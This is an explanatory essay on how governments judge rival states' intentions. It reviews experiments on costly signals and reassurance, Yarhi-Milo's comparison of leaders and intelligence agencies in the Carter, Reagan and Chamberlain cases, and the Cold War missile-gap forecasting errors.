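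Yoder does not rule out reassurance, and describes two ways a declining power could learn more about a rising one. It could contain the rising state a little regardless of how that state behaved, which would reduce what a hostile state gained by pretending to be benign, but also what a benign state gained by being open. Or it could withdraw from a region and watch what the rising state did, since a hostile state with less to fear is more likely to reveal its hostility. Withdrawing would be informative, but the declining power might lose the region.

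### Regime type and ideology

Two of the scholars who answered Rosato in the exchange by Glaser and colleagues look for evidence of a rival's intentions in its type of government. One of them, John Owen, argues that liberal democracies can recognize one another as peaceful. Liberals believe that people everywhere are better off free and at peace, so they expect a state governed on those principles to be reasonable, and they distrust dictatorships. Elections and a free press let them restrain a leader who wants war with another democracy. Owen says this works only if each side sees the other as liberal. Many Americans regarded Britain as a monarchy when they went to war with it in 1812. By the time the two countries came close to war over Venezuela's border in 1895, Britain had given most of its men the vote, and many more Americans considered it a fellow democracy.

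Mark Haas makes a broader argument about ideological distance, the gap between the political principles of two countries' leaders. Leaders who are far apart expect conflict with each other, and each may fear that the other's example will encourage revolution at home. Leaders with similar beliefs fear each other less, even if those beliefs are not liberal. Europe's conservative monarchies cooperated for decades after 1815, partly because they all feared the same revolutionaries.

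The theory of costly signals helps explain why a state's regime might be good evidence of its intentions. A dictator who wanted to pass for a democrat would have to permit opposition parties and independent newspapers, either of which might bring him down. Few would take that risk to deceive a neighbor. Kydd has suggested that individual leaders could send a similar signal by publicly supporting a pacifist ideology, which would constrain what they could do later. Yoder answers that this would also constrain them in dealing with third countries that were genuinely dangerous.

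Rosato rejects both arguments. Even if Owen and Haas are right, a rival's regime type is more useful for forming an initial estimate of its intentions than for revising that estimate, because regimes change slowly while plans can change within weeks. Regime type is also least helpful between states that most need reassurance, such as a democracy and a one-party state, because Haas's theory predicts that they will suspect each other whatever either one plans. His theory also mainly describes leaders' beliefs, which may be wrong.

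### Do receivers change their minds?

All of this assumes that the observer reasons roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) tested this by having people play signaling games for money. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts. But receivers were equally likely to back down whether or not the sender signaled.

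For the later article on the four mechanisms, Quek surveyed 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. Each read about a Country X that threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Making the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and X paid it through one of the four mechanisms. The respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

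| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Compared with no cost, a high cost added 0.85 points for sunk costs, 0.46 for tied hands and 1.84 for reducible costs. The 0.35-point increase for installment costs could be due to chance. A low cost helped only when it was reducible. Fearon had already suggested that a half-hearted signal can reveal weakness, because a resolved state would have sent a costlier one, so this result is less of a problem for the theory than it looks.

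The averages in the "no cost" column are harder to explain. They run from 3.11 to 4.45, even though a threat that costs nothing is the same threat in every row. The wording alone seems to have shifted the ratings by as much as 1.34 points, more than a high cost did for three of the four mechanisms. Reducible costs look especially effective partly because their no-cost average was so low. At high cost, they scored almost the same as tied hands.

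Those experiments were about threats. The evidence on reassurance is more discouraging. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that respondents believed another state was being aggressive when it mobilized a small part of its army, but did not believe it was being conciliatory when it removed even a large part. Some of that doubt is sensible, because a hostile state has reason to fake a friendly gesture. Treating a small mobilization as proof of deep hostility is harder to justify, since frightened states mobilize too.

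Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments on Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. Doves, who worried less about rivals to begin with, were easier to reassure than hawks, and the signal Iran sent by accepting limits left the public more divided than before. Kertzer and his co-authors attribute this to motivated skepticism, which means accepting evidence that fits one's beliefs and finding fault with evidence that doesn't.

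Defenders of the theory have a partial answer, because two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and end up disagreeing more. Suppose a dove thinks there is a 30% chance that Iran is hostile. The dove also thinks that 80% of benign states would sign such an agreement, but only 20% of hostile ones. After the signing, the dove's estimate should fall to about 10%. A hawk starts with a 70% chance that Iran is hostile and agrees about benign states, but thinks that 70% of hostile ones would sign too, to escape sanctions and cheat later. The hawk's estimate should fall only to about 67%, so the gap grows from 40 points to 57.

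The drawback of this defense is that if observers decide for themselves how often a hostile state would take an action, a sender cannot make the action convincing just by making it more costly. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a successful signal requires some knowledge of the recipient. A gesture designed to persuade the doves in a rival's government may have no effect on the hawks, who may control its defense policy.

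Yoder and Haynes provide the most direct test of whether reassurance works. They had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play their version of Kydd's game in 18 sessions, which produced 8,046 observations. Players were paired at random for each game and knew only the chance that their partner was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three). After the first round, they guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

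The players' behavior changed in the directions Kydd predicted. As the first-round stakes rose, hostile players stopped cooperating sooner than benign ones. Benign players made up under 60% of those who cooperated at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Partners became more trusting after a costlier gesture. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were neither very low nor very high.

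The effects were much smaller than in the model. At the best level of stakes, just over 40% of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. Even with the highest initial trust, the figure never passed 54%, although the model predicts 100%. When trust was low, 60% to 80% of benign pairs ended in conflict, even at middling stakes, where the model predicts that reassurance should be possible. An offensive realist could cite these pairs as proof that people often fight even when they have no reason to.

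But defecting cost the benign players money. They defected 43% of the time even in situations where cooperating in the first round would have earned them more on average, given how the others were actually playing. In one such situation, cooperating was worth 91 cents over the game and defecting 65 cents. The defectors were also worse judges of their partners, guessing their type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. These results give some support to offering the theory as advice, since the people who ignored it did worse, but they count against expecting governments to follow it unprompted.

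Officials might do better than students, and Yoder and Haynes allow for that possibility. But Quek cites a 2018 study in which political elites responded to costly signals much as a national sample did, so defenders of the theory should not count on it. Experience may still help, and a government can watch a rival for years, while the players had two rounds. If 60% of benign states and 40% of hostile ones would make each withdrawal, and each is an independent choice, five in a row should lower a 50% suspicion of hostility to about 12%. They would lower it much less if all five were part of one plan to deceive.

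## The case that leaders and intelligence agencies trust different evidence

Students playing a game for a few dollars may not judge a rival as a president would, but officials leave memos, minutes and diaries that record what they think a rival wants and why. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from Britain and the United States, and interviewed officials from the period, to see which evidence officials used. She found that neither the capabilities thesis nor the behavior thesis described everyone. Presidents, prime ministers and their closest advisers relied on evidence they found personally convincing, while intelligence agencies relied mostly on counts of the rival's weapons. She calls this the selective attention thesis.

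### Impressions and inventories

The thesis's claim about leaders, called the subjective credibility hypothesis, is that the same action can be good evidence to one official and worthless to another. A hawk who sees a rival withdraw its troops may suspect a trick or decide that the rival ran short of money, and either way learns nothing new about the rival's aims. A dove will probably take the withdrawal as good news. Kertzer and his co-authors later found much the same split among Americans judging the Iran agreement.

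Leaders also have their own theories about which signs predict a rival's behavior. A minister who believes that governments in trouble at home start wars to distract their people will be alarmed by riots in a rival's capital, while a colleague who doubts the theory will not. Yarhi-Milo takes this point from Robert Jervis, whom *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen* (Campbell-Seremetis, 2020) credits with pioneering the research on misperception in international politics. Jervis had argued since the 1970s that statesmen tend to fit new information to what they already believe. He also gave the name "index" to behavior that observers trust because they think the other side can't easily fake it, such as a tremor in the voice.

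The last ingredient is vividness. Information is vivid if it is concrete, close at hand and emotionally interesting, and people remember it better and give it more weight than it deserves. A president will remember an afternoon with a foreign leader more vividly than a table of missile counts, however reliable the table is. Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary*, the 2014 book that grew out of the same research, treats vividness as a separate hypothesis and looks for it in the impressions leaders form when they meet the other side and in litmus tests, which are demands a leader believes he has put to the rival. If the rival then does what the leader wanted, the leader feels reassured, even if the rival did it for some other reason and never knew about the test.

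According to the book, personal impressions are likely to matter more when leaders have enough authority to act on their own judgment. Leaders will care less about a counterpart's character if the counterpart seems to have little power at home. They are more likely to go by instinct when other information is scarce or contradictory, or when a crisis leaves them no time to think. Personality matters too, since a leader who distrusts reports from the bureaucracy will rely more on his own opinion.

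The organizational expertise hypothesis applies to intelligence agencies. Soldiers and tanks are based in known garrisons and have to train in the open from time to time, so an agency can count them and track their numbers for years. It hires people who are good at this and gives them most of its budget. When a president asks what the rival intends, the agency has no comparable method for judging intentions, so it relies on counting forces. Analysts therefore do what the capabilities thesis says everyone should do, but they do it because of their training and equipment, not because arms are necessarily the best guide to intentions.

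### Telling the theses apart

The theses make different predictions about an arms treaty. If the capabilities thesis is right, officials should become less suspicious when the rival starts destroying missiles, and they should cite that destruction when they explain why they feel safer. If the behavior thesis is right, they should become less suspicious when the rival signs, and they should cite the signature. The selective attention thesis predicts that presidents and analysts will differ, which neither of the other theses gives a reason to expect.

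Yarhi-Milo first tested whether perceptions of the rival changed when its forces or its conduct changed, and then whether people cited the forces or the conduct to explain their views. The second test guards against coincidence, because opinions about a rival may change at the same time as its arsenal for an unrelated reason.

She studied American views of the Soviet Union under Carter and in Reagan's second term, and British views of Germany before the Second World War. Two of the cases should have been easy for the rival theses to explain. German rearmament in the 1930s was so fast that a minister who judged intentions by arms could hardly have missed it. In 1987 and 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev gave up about as much as leaders ever do to reassure a rival.

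She gauged the agencies' views from documents that pool the judgments of several services. In the American cases, these were the National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence agencies' coordinated written judgments. In the British case, they were the reports of the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the army, navy and air force.

Yarhi-Milo's own thesis is harder to refute than the other two. She concedes that it can't predict when a given leader will change his mind, only that a hawk is likely to be slower than a dove to accept good news. She adds that it is hard to predict which aspects of a counterpart's behavior a leader will notice. The thesis can therefore fit many outcomes, so the most useful part of the test is the contrast it does predict between leaders and agencies.

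### Carter, Brzezinski and Vance

When Carter took office in 1977, he was optimistic about détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers that had begun earlier in the decade. His officials soon had plenty to worry about, whether they judged the Soviet Union by its weapons or by its actions. Soviet missiles were on course to be able to destroy about four-fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos by 1980 or 1981. Between 1975 and 1980 the Soviet Union also involved itself in 26 conflicts, covertly or at a low level in 24 of them and with direct military force in Ethiopia and Afghanistan.

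Of the three, Brzezinski had the lowest initial opinion of the Soviet Union and was the first to call it expansionist. On February 17, 1978, as Soviet and Cuban forces were helping Ethiopia, he sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet weapons. In another report he wrote that the buildup went beyond what deterrence required, but he added that "we do not know why the Soviets are doing this". He seldom cited Soviet missiles as evidence, though they could have strengthened his case.

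Vance thought the same interventions were within the bounds of acceptable competition. By May 1978 he was worried enough about Brzezinski's influence to ask for a formal review of policy toward Moscow. Carter hesitated between them. He sounded harsher in public, but he still regarded the Soviet role in Ethiopia as opportunism. In the fall of 1979 Washington panicked over reports that a Soviet combat brigade had arrived in Cuba, though it turned out to have been there since 1962. Brzezinski took the brigade as further proof of expansionism, but Carter and Vance didn't.

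The invasion of Afghanistan that December changed Carter's mind. He said in January 1980 that it had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else since he took office. Yarhi-Milo thinks the burden the invasion placed on Moscow was only part of the reason. In June 1979 Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna and told Congress that the two now understood each other better "as leaders and as men". When Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had invited the troops in, Carter took it as an insult to his intelligence.

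Carter probably did feel betrayed. But he also argued, as any observer could have, that the Soviet invasion of a previously nonaligned country was a radical departure from Soviet policy since the Second World War. The behavior thesis therefore explains Carter fairly well. Its real difficulty is explaining Vance, who called the invasion an "aberration" and still believed that the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic.

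The agencies disagreed among themselves almost as much as Carter's advisers did. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau saw the Soviet Union as opportunistic, while the military agencies saw it as expansionist. But the agencies were arguing about Soviet strength and Moscow's confidence in it, and their Estimates hardly mentioned the interventions that Brzezinski and Vance were arguing about. Agencies that thought Moscow was confident in its strength predicted a more aggressive foreign policy, and those that rated its forces lower predicted a milder one. In the 1978 Estimate on Soviet policy, the agencies expected assertive behavior to continue as long as Moscow believed the West was getting weaker and the Soviet Union stronger. A year later Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, wrote that the Soviets would probably try to gain as much political advantage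 as possible from their growing superiority.

Turner later recalled briefing a president who had other sources. When they disagreed about what Brezhnev would do next, Turner had to allow that Carter might understand Brezhnev better, because Carter had met him and Turner had not.

### Reagan, Shultz and Weinberger

If Americans had judged Soviet intentions by Soviet arms, they would have stayed suspicious throughout Reagan's second term. The US defense establishment believed that the Soviet Union was modernizing its nuclear forces and that its alliance, the Warsaw Pact, was ahead of NATO in nearly every category. The agencies thought that even the December 1987 treaty abolishing the two countries' intermediate-range missiles did not reduce the Soviet ability to fight a nuclear war. The American assessment of the military balance changed only in late 1989, after Gorbachev had begun cutting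 his conventional forces.

Reagan changed his mind well before that, as did his secretary of state, George Shultz, who had started out less hawkish. In December 1985, after his first summit with Gorbachev, Reagan still said that Gorbachev was committed to traditional Soviet goals, and in 1986 he said he had no illusions about Soviet intentions. He began to reconsider in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted the American proposal on intermediate-range missiles.

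Two developments in the spring of 1988 persuaded both men. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, which suggested that Moscow no longer insisted on keeping every communist government in power. Gorbachev also proposed reforms for a Communist Party conference to consider, including competitive elections with secret ballots and an independent judiciary. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the reforms "nothing short of revolutionary in the Soviet context".

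The behavior thesis would predict all of this, but Reagan also gave weight to things that required Gorbachev to give up very little. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some of them began receiving exit permits, he counted this among the "real deeds" coming from Moscow. He also wrote of a "chemistry" that produced something close to friendship. Shultz believed the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, when he said privately in September 1987 that Soviet troops would be out of Afghanistan within a year.

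The dates suggest that friendship alone would not have been enough. Reagan spent long hours with Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985 and in Reykjavik in 1986 and still thought the Soviet Union was expansionist. He changed his mind only after Gorbachev had made concessions that required large sacrifices. Yarhi-Milo allows for this, and argues that the meetings helped Reagan see the concessions as sincere. That is plausible, but nobody can tell from a single case how much the meetings added.

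Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense until November 1987, is the clearest case in which the behavior thesis fails. In his 1990 memoir he acknowledged that Gorbachev had dropped his "non-negotiable" demands and agreed to exactly the kind of treaty Reagan had wanted. But he did not think that this or the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". As late as 2002 he said that Gorbachev was still a committed communist. One of several possible explanations Yarhi-Milo mentions is that Weinberger had spent much less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan or Shultz had. He had also left office before the most persuasive events of 1988, but he still hadn't changed his mind years later.

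The agencies also held to their view of Soviet aims longer than Reagan did. Their 1985 Estimate explained Soviet interest in arms control as a way to slow American weapons programs. A late 1987 Estimate described Gorbachev's friendliness as a clever way to advance communism by winning friends in poorer countries. According to Yarhi-Milo, the available Estimates show no change in the agencies' view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. An Estimate issued that November, five days after the Berlin Wall fell, still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

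Analysts did notice Gorbachev's behavior, but they thought he was acting this way because the Soviet economy was falling behind and Moscow needed a quiet decade to catch up and rearm. This suspicion was reasonable in 1986, because a peaceful Gorbachev would have done many of the same things as a patient, hostile one. It became less reasonable with each concession that would have been hard to reverse, such as the proposal for competitive elections.

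Shultz said later that he had little confidence in the agencies' reports on the Soviet Union. In an interview with Debenedetti (2016), published as *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo said that Reagan had "essentially ignored" the agencies' view of Gorbachev.

### Chamberlain and the Chiefs of Staff

Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to overturn the status quo in Eastern Europe. He based this partly on Hitler's book and on German speeches and broadcasts, and his advice was to "listen to the Germans themselves".

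The case for ignoring speeches, which are easy to make and don't bind the speaker, is strongest when they are friendly, because a state planning to expand has little reason to advertise the fact. Vansittart was listening to what the Nazi leadership told its own people, some of which was embarrassing abroad.

Most of his colleagues took longer. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, German territory that the peace settlement after the First World War had demilitarized. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, concluded that Germany would not respect its treaties. Neville Chamberlain, then a member of the Cabinet, thought Germany was opportunistic and had limited aims. He still thought so in March 1938, when he was prime minister and Germany annexed Austria. He told a committee that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would not fit Hitler's policy, which was to bring Germans into the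 Reich and leave other nationalities out.

In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he would not believe in German aggression against Britain unless Germany broke the 1935 agreement that limited the size of its navy. If it did, he would be "quite certain" about its intentions. This test was clear, but Germany could take over most of central Europe by land without breaking the naval agreement.

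Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938, during the crisis over the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Earlier that month, in a remark quoted by Campbell-Seremetis, he had complained that the fate of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". After their first meeting, he wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but had also got the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

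Chamberlain told the Cabinet that he had some personal influence over Hitler, and that it was crucial to know whether Hitler was telling the truth when he said he wanted racial unity and not the domination of Europe. Some ministers preferred to judge Hitler by his record of broken promises. Lord Halifax, who had succeeded Eden, was also losing faith. He could not forget that Hitler "had given us nothing" and was dictating terms as if he had won a war.

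Over the winter, intelligence reports suggested that Hitler was considering an attack in the west. Halifax thought them impossible to ignore, but Chamberlain preferred the reassuring reports from Henderson, who wrote on March 9, 1939 that Hitler was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman. Within a week German troops had occupied Prague. Chamberlain told the Cabinet that nobody could rely on any assurance from the Nazi leaders, and wrote to his sister, "I cannot feel safe with Hitler."

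Yarhi-Milo argues that the invasion affected Chamberlain so strongly partly because Hitler had broken promises made to him in person. As with Carter, a less emotional explanation is that Hitler had done something Chamberlain predicted in 1938 he would not do, which was to take territory inhabited mainly by non-Germans. Halifax said this was why he thought the invasion was significant. Chamberlain's trust in Hitler before March is harder to explain that way, since his colleagues were already pointing to Hitler's record.

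The Chiefs of Staff rarely discussed what Hitler wanted. When they did, they reasoned from the state of his army and air force. In 1934 they considered Germany weaker than Britain and expected it to avoid a war that might bring Britain in. In late 1936 they saw that Germany was aiming for superiority and judged its intentions to be more hostile. They wrote that the danger would grow as Germany became readier for war.

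They then tried to estimate when Germany would be ready for war. According to a report of November 1937, the German general staff was unlikely to consider the army strong enough for a land offensive before 1939 or 1940. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany, even if it kept expanding at a steady rate, would not be prepared for war before January 1942. That November, the British military attaché in Berlin expected war in the autumn of 1939, when the German army would be at peak efficiency.

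War came in September 1939. The April estimate may have been roughly right about German readiness, since Germany went to war with a smaller navy and fewer reserves than its own planners wanted. The mistake was to assume that Hitler would wait until he was as ready as a careful British general would have wanted to be. Anyone who infers a rival's plans from its forces has to assume how much risk the rival will accept, because that can't be determined by counting divisions.

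### The theses against the observers

The table gives Yarhi-Milo's verdicts on how well each thesis describes each group. "Consistent" means the evidence fits the thesis but also fits another.

| Thesis | Carter and advisers | Reagan and advisers | British ministers | US agencies, both periods | British Chiefs of Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Weak | Weak | Weak | Consistent | Consistent |
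| Behavior | Moderate | Moderate | Partial | Weak | No separate verdict |
| Selective attention | Strong | Strong | Strong | Consistent | Consistent |

The "weak" entries in the first row are the most secure finding. In all three cases, political leaders saw a rival arming, or believed they did, but almost never cited its weapons as their main evidence of what it wanted. German rearmament still alarmed British ministers and limited what they could do about Hitler, and Brzezinski thought Soviet missiles affected American security whatever their purpose. Mearsheimer's claim that states assume the worst about each other does not describe these leaders, although he could reply that Chamberlain should have assumed the worst.

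We can't use the agencies' columns to choose between the capabilities thesis and the organizational expertise hypothesis, because both predict that analysts will infer a rival's intentions from its weapons. Yarhi-Milo argues for the organizational expertise hypothesis on the grounds that if arms were simply the best evidence of intentions, leaders would have used them too. This is a good argument as long as leaders and analysts were answering the same question.

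Intelligence agencies may have focused on capabilities because that was their assignment. In Britain the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff left the assessment of Hitler's intentions to another department. Yarhi-Milo accepts that this rules out firm conclusions about the British agencies. The American documents pose a similar problem, because many of the Estimates she quotes belong to a series on Soviet capabilities for strategic nuclear conflict and would naturally focus on weapons. Her best reply is the 1978 Estimate, from a separate series on Soviet goals in the world. It mentioned Soviet conduct over arms control and détente, but also relied mainly on the balance of forces.

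Coordinated documents also hide dissent. The Estimates recorded some minority views, but agencies that disagreed negotiated the text, and rival agencies can at least discuss warhead counts in the same terms. In April 1986 the CIA's own specialists on the Soviet Union complained that the projections of Soviet strategic forces were too high. A study of a single agency might therefore find more varied reasoning than appears in the Estimates, and Yarhi-Milo recommends such studies. She also notes that analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then using those forces as evidence of intentions.

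That circle suggests another objection, that beliefs about the enemy may influence analysts as much as presidents. *The Image of the Enemy* is a collection on how agencies have analyzed their adversaries since 1945. According to a review in Reviews in History, one of its themes is that preconceptions about how cunning or hostile a main enemy is can cloud an agency's judgment. The Estimates of the 1980s fit this description rather well. The analysts who saw Gorbachev's concessions as a deception were doing what the subjective credibility hypothesis predicts hawkish politicians will do. If preconceptions affect both groups, the line between them is less sharp than the table suggests.

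Academic reviewers received Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* warmly. Its publisher quotes praise from Jervis and from Charles Glaser, whose own theory is among those she tests, though publishers select favorable comments. Mark Haas, who reviewed the book for *Political Science Quarterly*, found its conclusions convincing. He had earlier explained the Reagan case differently, arguing that most American leaders trusted Gorbachev only when he proposed democratic institutions, because they believed Soviet ideology caused Soviet aggression. Reagan often said something similar. Yarhi-Milo answers that ideology and institutions changed together, so nobody can separate their effects, and she acknowledges that she did not test ideology systematically.

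As in the Iran case, a defender of costly signals can use Bayes' rule here, but this time the two observers can start with the same suspicions. Reagan's view of the Soviet Union in 1985 was closer to Weinberger's than to Shultz's. Suppose Reagan and Weinberger both put the chance of hostile Soviet intentions at 90% and thought 60% of benign governments in Gorbachev's position would leave Afghanistan. If Reagan thought only 10% of hostile governments would leave, the withdrawal should have lowered his estimate to 60%. If Weinberger thought half of them would leave to save money, his estimate should have fallen only to 88%. Jervis's point about private theories is therefore compatible with rational inference. Weinberger's apparent refusal to change his estimate at all and Chamberlain's confidence in his personal impression of Hitler are harder to reconcile with rational inference.

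Yarhi-Milo's study has two further limits. All three cases show democracies judging autocracies, because the archives of autocracies are too thin for this kind of work. A dictator whose intelligence chiefs fear him might weigh evidence quite differently. Yarhi-Milo also did not test who was right. Chamberlain and Reagan both trusted their impressions of a rival leader they had met, and this served Reagan much better, but two cases with opposite results can't show whether the method works.

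### How much a meeting is worth

Leaders still rely on their personal impressions of other leaders. After meeting Vladimir Putin in 2001, President George W. Bush said he had looked him in the eye and got "a sense of his soul". Winston Churchill once said that poor Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but added, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin."

Meeting in person lets leaders observe tone of voice, posture and other cues that people can't fully control. They can also ask questions and watch how the other person answers. A meeting can be the best available source on a government in which a few people make the decisions. But politicians tend to overrate their ability to judge character, and those who reach the top of a dictatorship are likely to be good at deception. Yarhi-Milo called the method "highly biased" in her interview with Debenedetti, but said that leaders see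 such meetings as an opportunity.

How much Chamberlain should have learned depends on how often a liar would have seemed sincere. Suppose he initially saw a 50% chance that Hitler would break his word. If 90% of honest leaders and 80% of dishonest ones would have made a good impression, his estimate should have fallen to 47%. If only half of the dishonest ones would have, it should have fallen to 36%, which is still much too high to justify the confidence he expressed to the Cabinet.

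Other scholars have asked whether leaders can do better than this. Marcus Holmes, in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, uses findings from neuroscience to argue that people in the same room can detect each other's intentions to a useful degree. Nicholas Wheeler argues in *Trusting Enemies* that two leaders who form a personal bond may come to interpret each other's signals more accurately. Yarhi-Milo has reviewed both books and, with Holmes, has studied the role of empathy at peace summits. None of this work solves the problem of the skilled liar, because a faked bond feels the same as a real one to the person being deceived. In laboratory studies, most people detect lies only slightly better than chance.

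A government that wants to reassure a rival has to persuade at least two audiences, the rival's leaders and its intelligence agencies. Private promises may impress the rival's president without affecting its intelligence estimates, while missiles the government builds for its own safety will appear in those estimates at once. Yarhi-Milo advises governments to expect foreign intelligence agencies to treat their weapons as evidence of their intentions, but not to fear that foreign leaders will assume the worst because of those weapons. An arms cut would influence the agencies only after they had seen and counted it, which in Gorbachev's case took most of a year from the announcement.

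## What analysts did when a rival's weapons program was hidden

The agencies that were slow to believe Gorbachev were at least able to count his missiles and divisions. Analysts can't count the weapons in a hidden program, but the officials who read their reports still want a number. So analysts have to ask what a country like the rival would probably build, and the answer depends on what they think the rival wants.

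Yarhi-Milo found circular reasoning in the Estimates, from assumed intentions to estimated forces and back to intentions. To see how this starts, suppose an agency has no photographs of a rival's missiles. It thinks the rival is equally likely to be aggressive, with 400 missiles, or cautious, with 40. It reports the average, 220. A reader who mistakes this for a count sees far more missiles than a cautious state would want, and decides there is a 90% chance that the rival is aggressive. If the agency accepts that conclusion, its next report will put the number at 364, although nobody has learned anything new about the rival.

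### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Until then American agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, calls their reaction "somewhat panicked". The agencies moved the date up to 1958 or 1959, and in December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs in place by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. Americans called the expected Soviet lead the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

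The actual number in 1961 was four.

The agencies had some real evidence. Radar stations in Turkey and elsewhere tracked Soviet test flights, and German scientists returning from the Soviet Union described the early work. According to the National Security Archive's *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020), the Soviets did not yet encrypt their telemetry, the data a missile radios back during a test, whereas most countries apparently do now. But test flights revealed little about how many missiles the factories were making or where the army was putting them. In a June 1961 annex on its methods, the CIA (1961) explained that its bomber figures rested on good information about production and military units, while its missile figures relied much more on indirect evidence and "insights drawn from Soviet military thinking".

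According to Garthoff, analysts were unsure how well the tests had gone, how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and whether Soviet leaders intended a maximum effort. When in doubt, they leaned toward the worst case. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile must have problems, while the Air Force thought it had none and that the Soviets were already deploying it. The pause was consistent with both explanations, and neither side changed its view.

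The agencies' forecasts also matched their interests. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) compares their 1960 forecasts of Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles and bombers built in response, expected 200, and the CIA expected 150. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected 50. Their forecast came closest, but they would have had reason to prefer a low figure whatever the evidence.

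Going over the same evidence again did not help much. In their August 1960 Estimate, which the State Department has published as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies reported an "extensive re-examination of all available evidence" but still expected hundreds of ICBMs by 1963. They changed their minds in 1961, when satellite photographs showed that Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile before deploying more than a handful of the bulky first model. The agencies had somewhat overrated the missile, but their larger mistake was assuming that Moscow intended to deploy whatever it had as quickly as possible.

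The Air Force then used the circular reasoning described above. In December 1960 it dissented from an Estimate, arguing that Soviet strategic programs showed "a definite intent" to achieve military superiority as soon as possible. But programs of that size existed only in the forecasts, which already assumed a maximum effort. The Air Force added that over the next 24 months Moscow might use its advantage to force the United States to choose between war and backing down. The Cuban missile crisis came within that period, but Garthoff attributes it to Soviet weakness, and Moscow backed down.

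The other agencies mostly avoided this circular reasoning. They accepted missile forecasts that were far too high, but in the same Estimate they judged that the Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to deter an attack and would prefer to avoid war. Analysts can therefore overestimate a rival's capability without assuming hostile intentions, though the inflated estimate gives those who already suspect hostility a number to cite.

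Moscow had encouraged the mistake. The agencies' revised Estimate, reprinted in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, says that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated" an image of great ICBM strength. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes told the truth. In January 1960 he gave the size of his armed forces as 3,624,000, about 700,000 below the American estimate. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, ordered a review, and the military services often couldn't justify their figures when the CIA pressed them. The agencies conceded that Khrushchev was "substantially correct". An analyst who dismissed all his statements would have been right to doubt the missile claims but would have overestimated the size of his armed forces.

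### The error in the other direction

By 1963 the agencies could use satellites to count existing Soviet ICBMs accurately, and their forecasts for the next year or two were good, but their longer-term forecasts were now far too low.

| Forecast made | By | ICBMs forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint estimate | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
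| June 1961 | Air Force | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | 209 |
| October 1963 | Joint estimate | 400 to 700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | Joint estimate | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Joint estimate | 500 to 1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |

A photograph of today's missile sites can't show what a government will decide to build in five years, so the forecasts still depended on what analysts thought Moscow wanted. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) said that Soviet leaders were trying to build forces that could support their political aims, deter the West and fight a war if one came. Two years later, analysts explicitly assumed that Moscow wanted "a satisfactory deterrent". A few hundred well-protected missiles would have been enough to deter an attack, and analysts expected Soviet leaders to stop near that number.

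Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also cared mainly about deterrence and had already chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. The agencies had made a similar mistake about shorter-range missiles. In 1960 they thought the Soviet Union needed about 250 launchers for them, but by 1964 it had 709. The agencies were thinking mostly about weapons that could reach America, while Soviet planners were worried about NATO and American forces close to Soviet borders.

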